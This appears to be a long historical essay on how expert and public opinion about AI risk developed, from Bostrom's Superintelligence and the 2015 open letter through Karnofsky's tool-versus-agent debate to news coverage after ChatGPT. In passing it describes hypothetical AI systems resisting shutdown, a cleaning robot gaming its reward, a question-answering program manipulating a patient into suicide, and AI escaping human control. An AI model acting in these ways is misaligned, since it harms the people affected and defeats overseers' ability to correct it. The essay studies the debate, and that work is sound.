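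The new systems were neural networks built on ideas from the mid-1980s, which had needed far more computing power and data than anyone had at the time. Selman noted that nobody had predicted their success and that many researchers had given up on them. Yudkowsky had not foreseen it either, and had likened early hopes for neural networks to alchemy. In 2009, a panel of leading experts had taken comfort in its sense of where AI was going, but within a few years a method that many of them had written off changed the field's direction.

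Selman listed common sense as an open problem and was not predicting that human-level AI was close. His example was a large ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". People know at once that "it" means the table, but the programs of the time could not reliably work that out. Chatbots now answer such questions easily.

He also found no agreement on what researchers should do. The biologists of 1975 had faced an immediate danger to themselves and the public, and sealed laboratories had dealt with much of it. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous killer drones but could hardly ban face recognition, which already existed, or the autonomous systems that self-driving cars need. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate programs that monitored them.

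Selman was reporting an impression, not survey results. But he had chaired the panel whose attitude he now called out of date, which makes him a better witness than an outsider with a point to prove. His reason applies only to the objection about timing, because better perception was no evidence about what goals a powerful AI would have.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014, while opinion was shifting. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) thought the book's contribution was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to "a messy corpus of ideas" from the margins of academic thought. He did not regard it as deeply original, and he suggested that it drew a strong response partly because AI had recently advanced. Bostrom was also an Oxford philosopher, so readers who had dismissed the mailing-list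 writing of 2005 because of who wrote it could not easily dismiss his book for the same reason.

One of the book's main claims is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave an example in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He wrote that making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. Yudkowsky had assumed in 1996 that a superintelligence would become kind merely by becoming more intelligent, but nobody can count on this if the thesis is true.

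The computer scientist Ernest Davis reviewed Bostrom's book in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) and disputed that it would be especially difficult to make a machine behave ethically. MIRI replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Davis had attributed stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom had made, for instance that intelligence could be infinite or that building a generally intelligent machine would be easy.

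The roboticist Rodney Brooks later raised a related objection. He thought that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal people had given it would have to understand that it was causing them problems. Russell answered that the program might understand this perfectly well, but would carry on anyway if its goal did not include avoiding those problems. This seems right, but it leaves open how often developers would actually produce a machine that understood what people wanted and pursued something else. The orthogonality thesis does not settle that question, because it concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

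Elon Musk and Bill Gates both recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Musk, on Twitter, called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. According to *The Doomsday Invention*, most of the people who said there was no problem worked in AI, and many prominent researchers considered Bostrom's views implausible or a distraction, since the AI of the day could barely guide a robot through opening a door. Bostrom had written that no part of his argument depended on AI being close to a breakthrough, but many people missed this. Brundage complained in his review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, that mischaracterisations of the book were everywhere.

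### Puerto Rico and the open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, held a four-day conference for about 80 people in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The organisers included Horvitz, Selman, Russell and the three founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought the year before. The programme, which the institute published in *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), covered jobs, law and the prospects for human-level AI, with long afternoon breaks for discussion on the beach. The organisers kept journalists out so that people could speak freely.

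Selman gave his talk there, in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom and Musk spoke too, and Vinge and Yudkowsky joined the panel discussion with Shane Legg of DeepMind. Hanson was on the panel about the economy. AAAI's 2009 panel had included none of the people who had developed the argument online.

By the end of the conference, nearly everyone there had signed an open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, gives the letter's date as 11 January and the number of signatories as just over 70. Within about a year, more than 8,000 people had signed. They included LeCun, Hinton and at least eight of the 25 members of AAAI's panel, among them Etzioni.

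The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommended research to ensure that increasingly capable AI systems "do what we want them to do" and to avoid "potential pitfalls". It did not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control, so somebody who worried only about faulty self-driving cars could easily sign it in good conscience.

 

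Horvitz and Tom Dietterich, then AAAI's president, both signed the letter. Two weeks later, they wrote in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) that doomsday scenarios belonged more to science fiction. Someone could hold that view and still sign the letter, so a signature is weak evidence that the signatory feared extinction.

That October, in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz gave the kind of reason that was missing in 2009. They argued that an intelligence explosion would conflict with what computer scientists know about computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires. For many problems, the work grows so fast with the problem's size that a much better machine can handle only slightly larger cases. If designing a smarter AI is like that, each round of self-improvement will yield less than the last. This is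 a serious argument against unlimited growth, but it does not show that growth would stop near the human level, and they acknowledged that self-design might still produce "significant jumps". They wanted researchers to study loss of control even if the risk was very small and far off.

The letter came with a longer and much more explicit list of research topics, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published under the same title. In one short-term example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. In the long term, they wrote, a system choosing the best way to finish a task would have reason to avoid being switched off, much as Omohundro had argued. They proposed work on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist being shut down or changed.

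Russell and colleagues compared AI safety research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though a fire is unlikely. If, to use invented numbers, AI had a 1% chance of killing eight billion people and research removed a hundredth of that risk, the research would save 800,000 lives on average. But an insurer must pay after a fire, while research may not help at all, in which case the argument fails. The argument is also suspect if the probabilities are too small to distinguish from zero.

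They also quoted AAAI's panel in support, including its "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and its request for research. Their quotation leaves out the words in between, which extended the scepticism to large-scale loss of control and were more awkward for a research agenda about control than the words they quoted.

Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. The institute received nearly 300 applications and awarded about $7 million to 37 teams in the first round (Conn, 2015). Yudkowsky had once predicted that big money would lead scientists to relabel their existing work, but these totals cannot show how many applicants did so.

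### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng gave the best-known reply to these concerns in February 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He argued that people might one day settle Mars and overpopulate it, but nobody could do anything useful about that yet.

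Ng had a technical reason for thinking human-level AI was far off. Programs that translated between English and Chinese had already processed nearly all the text available in both languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng inferred that people must learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away and that AI's effect on jobs was a bigger worry. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that he made both points again a year later.

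The observation about data is still correct, since language models train on far more text than any child hears. But the inference drawn from it now looks wrong, because larger neural networks with more data and better designs came to translate very well, and to do much else, without learning the way people do.

Russell attacked the comparison itself. In January 2017 slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2017), he wrote that the world was behaving as if it were spending billions to move humanity to Mars with no plan for what came next. He later added that the people sent there would have nothing to breathe, drink or eat. He also asked when people should start preparing if an asteroid were due to hit the Earth in about fifty years. Nobody would wait until the year before, because nobody could say how long the preparations would take.

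The asteroid comparison answers the claim that a distant danger can wait. It is a weaker answer to Ng's other claim, that he did not know how to work on the problem productively, because engineers would at least know what an asteroid was. The list of research topics from Puerto Rico, published a month before his interview, was a better answer. Some of its topics suit today's AI poorly, such as using guarantees about a system's separate components to prove that the whole system is safe, but others suit it well, especially the question of how concepts that a machine has learned from people will carry over to radically new situations.

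LessWrong users disagreed about what Ng had denied. In the thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"), one user defended him, saying that not knowing how to make progress accurately described the field. Another separated three questions that Ng had treated as one: whether AI was close, whether intelligence brings good goals with it, and whether machines would turn evil as they do in films. Ng had clearly answered the first and third, but the third was irrelevant because neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky expected malice.

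### Which experts to believe

By 2015 journalists were contrasting the views of AI researchers with those of Musk, Hawking and Gates. For example, an article by the writer Ramez Naam quoted Michael Littman of Brown University, who called predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic. Polhemus (2015) noted the quotation on the university's computer science blog, in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*.

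Scott Alexander replied that May with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He recalled that around 2007 people had told him to come back when anyone but internet crackpots believed in the danger. Once famous scientists and businesspeople did, they asked for real AI experts instead. He listed ten living ones, among them Russell, McAllester, Legg and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the leading textbook on reinforcement learning, and added Alan Turing and Good. Legg had predicted that AI would pass the human level in the mid-2020s and that many people would refuse to accept that it had. His forecast has held up far better than Ng's forecast of centuries.

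The list disproved the claim that no serious AI researcher was concerned, but it could not show how common concern was. Alexander's criteria were also loose. He included people who expected a singularity soon as well as people who feared one, and Hans Moravec, a roboticist on the list, looked forward to machines taking over from humanity. A commenter added that people who believe in powerful AI are more likely to go into the field. Alexander answered that critics could not dismiss insiders as biased and outsiders as ignorant without ruling out everybody. Another reader pointed out that insiders could in fact be biased and outsiders ignorant.

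Alexander thought the two camps disagreed less than news coverage suggested. Both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem, and neither wanted to panic or ban AI research. LeCun, the most vocal sceptic, had said that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising deserved thought and precautions. Horvitz had said that expecting a virtual receptionist to take over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a jumbo jet, but also that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. LeCun's objection was to hype, which he blamed for killing AI four times in five decades, because funders cut budgets when the promises failed.

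Alexander was largely right about what people wanted done in 2015, when the request was modest, but less right about what they believed. LeCun still denied that machines would develop a drive for self-preservation, and agreeing to fund a few researchers did not resolve that disagreement. The agreement about policy also weakened later, when some of those who were worried began asking for a pause.

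### Etzioni's survey

Etzioni, by then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to measure expert opinion directly. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, who are chosen for long and significant contributions to the field. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty people (41%) replied. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the percentages, from which the numbers of people can be calculated.

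| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in MIT Technology Review, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity." He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he counted 74 of the 80 respondents as agreeing with him.

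Russell was one of the 54 who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Suppose one researcher expects superintelligence in 40 years and sees a one-in-five chance that it will kill everyone, while another expects it in 20 years and is sure it will be harmless. Etzioni's reading would count the first researcher as agreeing with him and the second as a possible alarmist. By the same logic, Dafoe and Russell wrote, people should ignore any climate catastrophe more than 25 years away.

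The question was a poor guide even to timing, because the answer "more than 25 years" covered both 26 years and a thousand. Russell and someone who shared Ng's view would both have chosen it. Dafoe and Russell joked that Etzioni could as easily have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. That would also have been an overstatement, because people can expect something to happen without thinking it inevitable.

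Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had asked about outcomes in an earlier survey. More than half of the respondents among the 100 most cited AI researchers gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. However, "bad" covers much more than extinction, and people who take the subject seriously may be more likely to answer such a survey. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, reported that a detailed comparison found the two surveys' results similar. The predicted dates were similar, but the researchers who ran the surveys drew opposite conclusions about danger.

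The 20 Fellows who answered "never" held the view that conflicts most directly with the argument. The same year, a report from a long-running Stanford study of AI said that, "unlike in the movies", no race of superhuman robots was on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell objected that the report gave no evidence. He suspected that the researchers who wrote it were defending their field against a perceived attack by saying it would never reach its goal. The reference to movies may have limited the claim to film robots, but if it covered superhuman AI in general, Russell was right that so strong a claim needed an argument.

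Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted the apology. He welcomed the agreement that scientists should use data to judge the risk and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements, but did not address the objection that a question about dates cannot measure worry.

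## A charity evaluator rejects the case in 2012 and accepts it by 2016

Holden Karnofsky read most of what the Singularity Institute and its supporters had published online, and in May 2012 he explained why he would not recommend the institute to donors. Four years later he made AI risk a major priority at a large philanthropic foundation. He wrote down his reasons both times, so readers can check which of them later evidence undermined. He later said his main mistake was assuming that AI researchers ignored the argument for AI risk because they knew what was wrong with it.

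Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had started GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with proven, cost-effective programmes, and readers kept asking about the Singularity Institute. In a short GiveWell blog post, *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off discussion of them. But he didn't think the institute was a good place to send money. Two years later he explained why at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, posted on LessWrong.

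### An AI that its makers believe is Friendly

Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the institute had built a superintelligence, along with a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched the machine on. The formal definition of safety might not match what the designers meant. It might match, but the designers' values might prove catastrophic in a way nobody had foreseen. Or the goals might be right but the machine's understanding of the world wrong, and the error might not show until the machine had already changed a great deal. He quoted a LessWrong user, Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers still get security proofs wrong after decades of practice.

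Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure, but it is less strange than it looks if one accepts the institute's own claim that a small error would be fatal. Suppose, for illustration, that a design relies on 50 independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be correct. The chance that all 50 are correct is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Engineers usually cope with such odds by testing, failing and fixing, and his main complaint was that the institute's plan left no room for that. This was a strong argument against launching such a machine, but it did not address the risk that somebody else would launch one.

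### Tools and agents

Karnofsky proposed building a different kind of AI. He described a tool and an agent as programs that take the same first step but differ in the next.

| Step | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculate which action would best achieve a goal, given the existing data | The same calculation |
| 2 | Show the user that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives | Carry out the action |

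Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. Suppose a driver asks for the quickest way to the airport, and the program displays a motorway route that takes 40 minutes, followed by a coast road that takes 50. A driver who knows the motorway floods in heavy rain can take the coast road, change the settings or ignore the program. An agent that ranked the routes the same way would set off down the motorway. The tool is safer because a person looks at the result before anything happens. Karnofsky added that the tool has no reason to trick the driver, since it isn't trying to get its route accepted.

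He thought that almost all software worked this way or could easily be made to, and that a very intelligent tool could help people work out how to make agents safe. But the institute seemed to him to assume that advanced AI would be an agent. When he asked for an argument, people referred him to Omohundro's paper on AI drives, which assumed the point he was questioning by defining an AI as a system that has goals and acts in the world to achieve them.

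He had worked out the idea a year earlier in emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype and supported the institute. In their published exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky sketched a short program that goes through the possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores it against what the user wants and reports the best one. Tallinn replied that it would be trivial to turn this into an agent. Somebody would only need to write a "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for what data to send over the internet to reach some goal, and then sends it. The goal in his example was to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. He also expected competition to push people to build such agents, because a tool sits idle while it waits for its user's next question, and a rival could use that time.

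Karnofsky agreed that the master program would probably work, but he doubted that people would connect one before they were very confident it was safe. He wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, which was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He worried more that a person might use the tool to take over the world.

### The replies

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, left open whether a tool might be the best design, but argued that a tool was much harder to specify than it sounded, especially the step that explains the plan to the user. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A superhuman planner might propose a DNA sequence for a cancer drug that no human could check. The program therefore needs some standard for selecting what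 to tell people.

Yudkowsky used a commenter's example to show how a plausible standard could fail. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program searches for a report that will prove accurate. It answers that he will die soon and nothing can prevent it. He believes this and kills himself, which makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Karnofsky's tool, as he defined it, would not do this. It picks a plan and then describes it, without choosing the description for its effect on the reader. But the English instruction "describe the plan clearly" doesn't specify what a program should leave out when it condenses billions of possibilities into a page, and Karnofsky didn't supply a rule for that. This gap matters more when the plan is hard to judge. In *Tools versus agents*, another LessWrong post, an AI asked to prevent human suffering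 comes up with two plans: killing everybody, or curing all diseases and making everyone young and immortal. A person could easily choose correctly between those two, but could hardly judge the DNA sequence.

Yudkowsky also denied that the institute had been negligent in not discussing tools. Good, Vinge and the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had all thought about the future of AI without treating tools as the obvious solution. He argued that most software does more than advise people. Computers reallocate memory without a user's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He thought people overlooked this because they notice only the software they interact with. Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, argued from incentives that even if six teams are careful enough to build only tools, a seventh can still build an agent.

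### The distinction and today's AI agents

When ChatGPT came out in 2022, it was close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool. It answered a user's question with text, and nothing else happened unless the user acted on it. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a later thread on a forum for effective altruists, one contributor judged that both sides had been "fairly wrong". AI had become far more general than supporters of the tool idea would have predicted, yet it was still "extremely non-agentic". This surprised the contributor, who had expected such general ability to require agency.

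That judgement is now out of date. By 2026, AI companies were selling agents that write and run programs, operate websites and work for hours without further instructions. Developers build many of them much as Tallinn described. A language model outputs an action, such as a command to run, and a fairly simple program carries it out and feeds the result back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished.

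Karnofsky was right that calculating and acting can be separate steps. The same model can give advice in a chat window or act in a loop, and many products let users require their approval for each action. But he overestimated how reluctant people would be to combine the two steps. Approving every command takes up the time the agent was supposed to save, so users are tempted to approve commands in bulk or turn the checks off. People have also connected mapping software to cars' controls, and passengers in several cities now pay to ride in driverless taxis.

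Developers have blurred the distinction further by rewarding models in training for completing tasks. The tendency to pursue a task is then partly in the model itself, so removing the loop doesn't eliminate it. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern writes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that even a program that only answers questions might manipulate its users into asking easy, useless ones, and that people could misuse a program that was perfectly safe.

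Some comfort came from the expectation that people would not build agents until they knew how to make them safe. The spread of agents removes that reason for comfort, though it does not prove that AI will escape human control.

### Would the early work matter?

Karnofsky also thought there was a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to look meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. His other 90% figure applied only if somebody built the sort of machine the institute had in mind, so the two don't conflict. He had told Tallinn that the institute's work was a bit like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. He thought specialised AI programs might change the world, or the study of AI, so much that anything written in 2012 became useless. He also thought programmers could measure the intelligence of an assistant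 such as Apple's Siri only by how helpful it was, so a successful project might produce friendly behaviour as a matter of course.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, had raised a similar doubt during Karnofsky's first phone call with Tallinn. He thought the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they probably would not apply to what actually happened.

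Some of this has held up well. Developers train chatbots to be helpful as part of making them useful at all, and they use little of the institute's early theory. But a model can do well on its developers' tests and still behave in ways they don't want, so developers have kept the distinction, mostly under the name "alignment".

### The institute and the appeal to tiny probabilities

Much of the critique concerned the institute as an organisation. Karnofsky thought that a group making such enormous claims should have won more impressive endorsements if it argued them well. He wanted it to test itself by producing something that outsiders could recognise as an achievement, such as a commercial product. He had seen no good evidence for its supporters' apparent belief that they were unusually rational. He had enjoyed Yudkowsky's posts on rationality but did not count them as evidence, observing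 that a person can write sensible essays about basketball without being able to play. He was also bothered by the theft of $118,803 from the institute in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080.

Muehlhauser had read a draft, and he told Karnofsky that his complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or mistaken in ways the institute had never clearly explained in writing. He put the argument about tools in the second group. Karnofsky counted these admissions in the institute's favour. Muehlhauser later recalled that when he took over the institute and phoned its advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

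Some supporters had told Karnofsky that the stakes were so high that even a minute chance of success would justify a donation. He called this a form of Pascal's Mugging, Yudkowsky's name for a puzzle in which a stranger demands money and promises something astronomically valuable in return. The stranger can always name a prize big enough to make paying look worthwhile, however little one trusts him.

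Karnofsky had already defended this view in the comments on GiveWell's 2010 post. Nick Beckstead, who later worked for him, argued there that a voter in a swing state might have a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody would call voting a mugging. Beckstead thought that a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly cut existential risk by one in a billion. In a world of seven billion people, that would save seven lives on average, even without counting future generations. Karnofsky replied that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he were confident of the odds, but objected to investing when all he could say about the odds was that they seemed very low. Beckstead suggested that even somebody unsure of the odds could say they were above some low threshold. Karnofsky answered that he couldn't comfortably put the institute's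 chance of success above any threshold.

The objection to arguing from tiny probabilities applied more to some of the institute's supporters than to the institute's own case. Yudkowsky also rejected that argument, and Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AI disaster at 10% or more.

### How he changed his mind

In September 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from sceptic to advocate. He gave a full account in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. When he first heard the argument in 2007, he felt unqualified to judge it, and he was influenced most by how few people with relevant expertise endorsed it. He assumed that every important subject has experts, and that the experts on this one had strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to engage. Then friends in technical jobs told him that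 they found the idea of a tool AI intuitive, and he came to suspect that the experts were thinking the same thing.

He began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. Their colleagues mostly took no interest in the subject or avoided it for fear of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

He was still far from convinced by MIRI, as the institute was by then called. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript of a meeting in October 2013 at which he, Amodei and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt questioned Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky. Much of the discussion was about which technical work would help. Muehlhauser guessed, correctly as it now seems, that the quickest route to human-level AI was "some massive kluge of machine learning". Steinhardt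 doubted that developers had to design a system around safety from the beginning. Yudkowsky replied that a system might work 10,000 times in simulation and still fail in the real world, because conditions there would differ from the tests.

The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did the most to change Karnofsky's mind. He had skimmed the book before publication, found its message very similar to MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. The favourable response surprised him. He didn't find criticisms of the book compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use anything like his own distinction between tools and agents. Friends in the field also told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues, so those colleagues could hardly have already had a refutation. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference finally convinced him.

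Progress in AI had also weakened his own argument. Karnofsky now thought that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward, might make an agent much easier to build than a tool. He had pictured a tool whose reasoning anyone could inspect, but deep learning made it very hard to see how a program reached its answers. In 2011 he had told Tallinn that superhuman chess programs came from people writing the right algorithm, not from a program that taught itself from the rules. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself to play superhuman chess from the rules.

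Karnofsky also dropped the charge of Pascal's Mugging, partly because of a conversation recorded in Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014). He found that the leading people at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute generally expected to defend probabilities of at least 1% or 10%. He also thought MIRI was better run than before. He could keep his view that a supposedly Friendly superintelligence would probably end in disaster, since that is, if anything, a reason to worry about AI.

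### Open Philanthropy's first grants

Karnofsky's change of mind mattered because of the money he could direct. In 2011, GiveWell had started a branch to look for giving opportunities outside its usual scope, and this became the Open Philanthropy Project, now called Coefficient Giving. Its main backers were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who had commented on a draft of the 2012 critique. In 2015, Open Philanthropy helped pay for the research grants the Future of Life Institute awarded after its Puerto Rico conference.

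The following year, Karnofsky declared the subject a major priority in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would, within 20 years, cause a change as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He feared both misuse and accidents, in which a capable system pursues a badly specified goal. His rough impression was that an accidental global catastrophe was not very likely, but that the stakes were so large that the risk might still matter a great deal. He also warned that publicity about the risks could lead to inaccurate reporting and premature regulation.

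The sums were modest at first. Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports a grant of $5.5 million to launch a centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, and puts Open Philanthropy's total for AI risk at about $7.5 million. Musk had given more than that the year before. Karnofsky described the commitment as a bet of senior staff time more than money. Dewey, who ran the programme, said in his talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) that the subject was still taking up a lot of that time.

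### What expert silence is worth

Karnofsky concluded that no academic field could claim to be the authority on AI risk. The subject combines technical and social questions, and it didn't bear on any problem computer scientists had to solve at the time. A successful machine-learning researcher might never have had the time or inclination to think about it.

If that is right, he could not learn much from researchers' silence, because they would have been silent whether they had refuted the argument or never considered it. He could learn more by asking them. To use invented numbers, suppose somebody is 80% sure that researchers have a good counterargument. If they do, a researcher who is asked will give it four times out of five, and if they don't, nine in ten will have nothing convincing to offer. One unconvincing answer should then lower the 80% to 47%, and a second, if it is independent,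 to 16%. But friends of friends in San Francisco were not an independent sample. The reception of Bostrom's book was a better test because the book gave critics everywhere a reason to publish their objections.

The case is not a reason to disregard experts who give their reasons, as several had by the end of 2015, including LeCun on self-preservation, Ng on timing, and Dietterich and Horvitz on the limits of self-improvement. Karnofsky judged their criticisms weak, but readers have to assess them one by one. His social circle had also changed by then. He shared a house with Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute, though he considered this a relatively minor influence.

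Taking ideas that experts ignore seriously is also risky, because many of them are wrong. Karnofsky decided to spend more time investigating odd but potentially important arguments, and to require less proof before concluding that experts had merely overlooked one. He still would not bet on such an idea until he had investigated it thoroughly.

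## News coverage and public opinion after ChatGPT

In 2016, when Karnofsky made AI risk a priority, very few members of the public thought AI might end humanity. That year the polling company YouGov gave Britons a list of possible causes of human extinction and asked them to choose up to three they thought most likely. Only 5% chose robots or artificial intelligence. The figure was 7% in February 2022 and 17% about fifteen months later, when AI was the only cause on the list whose share had risen (YouGov 2023).

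ChatGPT and the open letter calling for a pause in AI development both came out during those fifteen months, so the British poll cannot separate their effects. It does show that few people picked AI as an extinction risk before then, despite Bostrom's book and the warnings from Musk and Hawking.

### The release and its reach

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on 30 November 2022. Until then, most people had encountered AI only inside other products, where it recommended videos or filtered out harmful posts. Now they could type a request and get a fluent, though not always accurate, reply within seconds. They asked for song lyrics, emails and wedding speeches, and some used it as a therapist. A year later, 100 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to Bloomberg. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, said that people at business events used to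 ask her what AI was, but now worried that it would "take over the world".

Even people who did not use ChatGPT soon heard of it. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, surveyed the same panel of Dutch adults several times during 2023. In January and February, 56% had already heard of ChatGPT. Of those who had not, 38% had heard of it by the second survey, as had 39% of the remainder by the third and 28% of those still left by the fourth. These figures imply that about 12% (0.44 × 0.62 × 0.61 × 0.72) had still not heard of it by the autumn, ignoring people who left the panel.

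By 2026, roughly one in four US adults used a chatbot every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). But that spring, 26% of Americans said in YouGov's *Survey* (2026) that they never used AI tools.

### News coverage

Journalists were writing more about AI well before ChatGPT. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, cite several studies that date the growth from about 2014 to 2016. To find out what ChatGPT added, they collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 popular, free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. The articles covered the six months before and the six months after the release.

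The monthly average rose from 132 articles before ChatGPT's release to 842 after it, a little more than sixfold. The study's abstract gives the rise as tenfold, which does not match its own monthly figures. The true rise may be smaller, because the study collected its articles through Google in 2023, and Google may favour recent pages. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles dated from before the release, which seems too few to be a fair count.

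Ryazanov and colleagues then used a program that labels sentences by the kind of situation they describe. In a headline about artists warning against AI-generated images, for instance, the program labels a warning, with the artists as speakers and the images as the topic. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger, such as a warning, a risk or a crime, rose from 37.7% before the release to 44.8% after it. Length could explain part of that rise, because the average article mentioned AI 8.8 times before the release and 11.8 times after it, which left more chances for danger to come up. But length cannot explain why danger labels also rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all labels.

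Still, the rise in articles that touched on danger came more from the growth in coverage than from a change in its tone. By these percentages, there were about 50 such articles a month before the release and about 377 after it. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, there would have been about 317 a month after the release.

Little of the new material on danger clearly concerned extinction. Two coders each read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from before the release and half from after. The share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two thirds. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. The share about unspecified threats from AI also doubled, to nearly 30%. Some journalists may have had extinction in mind, but a reader could as easily have thought of lost jobs. The later period also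 included the pause letter and ended the day after the one-sentence statement on extinction, so some of the warnings came from coverage of the two.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) distinguished existential risks from immediate ones in Swedish newspaper opinion pieces. The researchers searched leading newspapers for pieces published between 2000 and October 2023 and kept the 74 that were about AI. Three academics divided these among themselves and classified each by its main argument. Thirty-two did not argue about risk, 31 concerned short-term risks, such as racial bias in police facial recognition, and 11 concerned long-term risks, which the researchers defined as hypothetical or existential. Articles about both kinds of risk became more common after ChatGPT's release, but those about short-term risks increased far more.

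A few people wrote the 11 long-term articles. Ten came from academics, two of those jointly with people in industry, and one mathematician wrote or co-wrote four. No politician, non-profit or computer scientist wrote one, although computer scientists wrote more of the academic articles than people in any other discipline. One of the study's researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written an article in February 2023 arguing that scaremongering about AI hid the real problems, and a colleague classified it for the study. The exact counts mean little with so few articles and apparently only one reader for each, but a few doubtful classifications are unlikely to explain a gap of 31 to 11.

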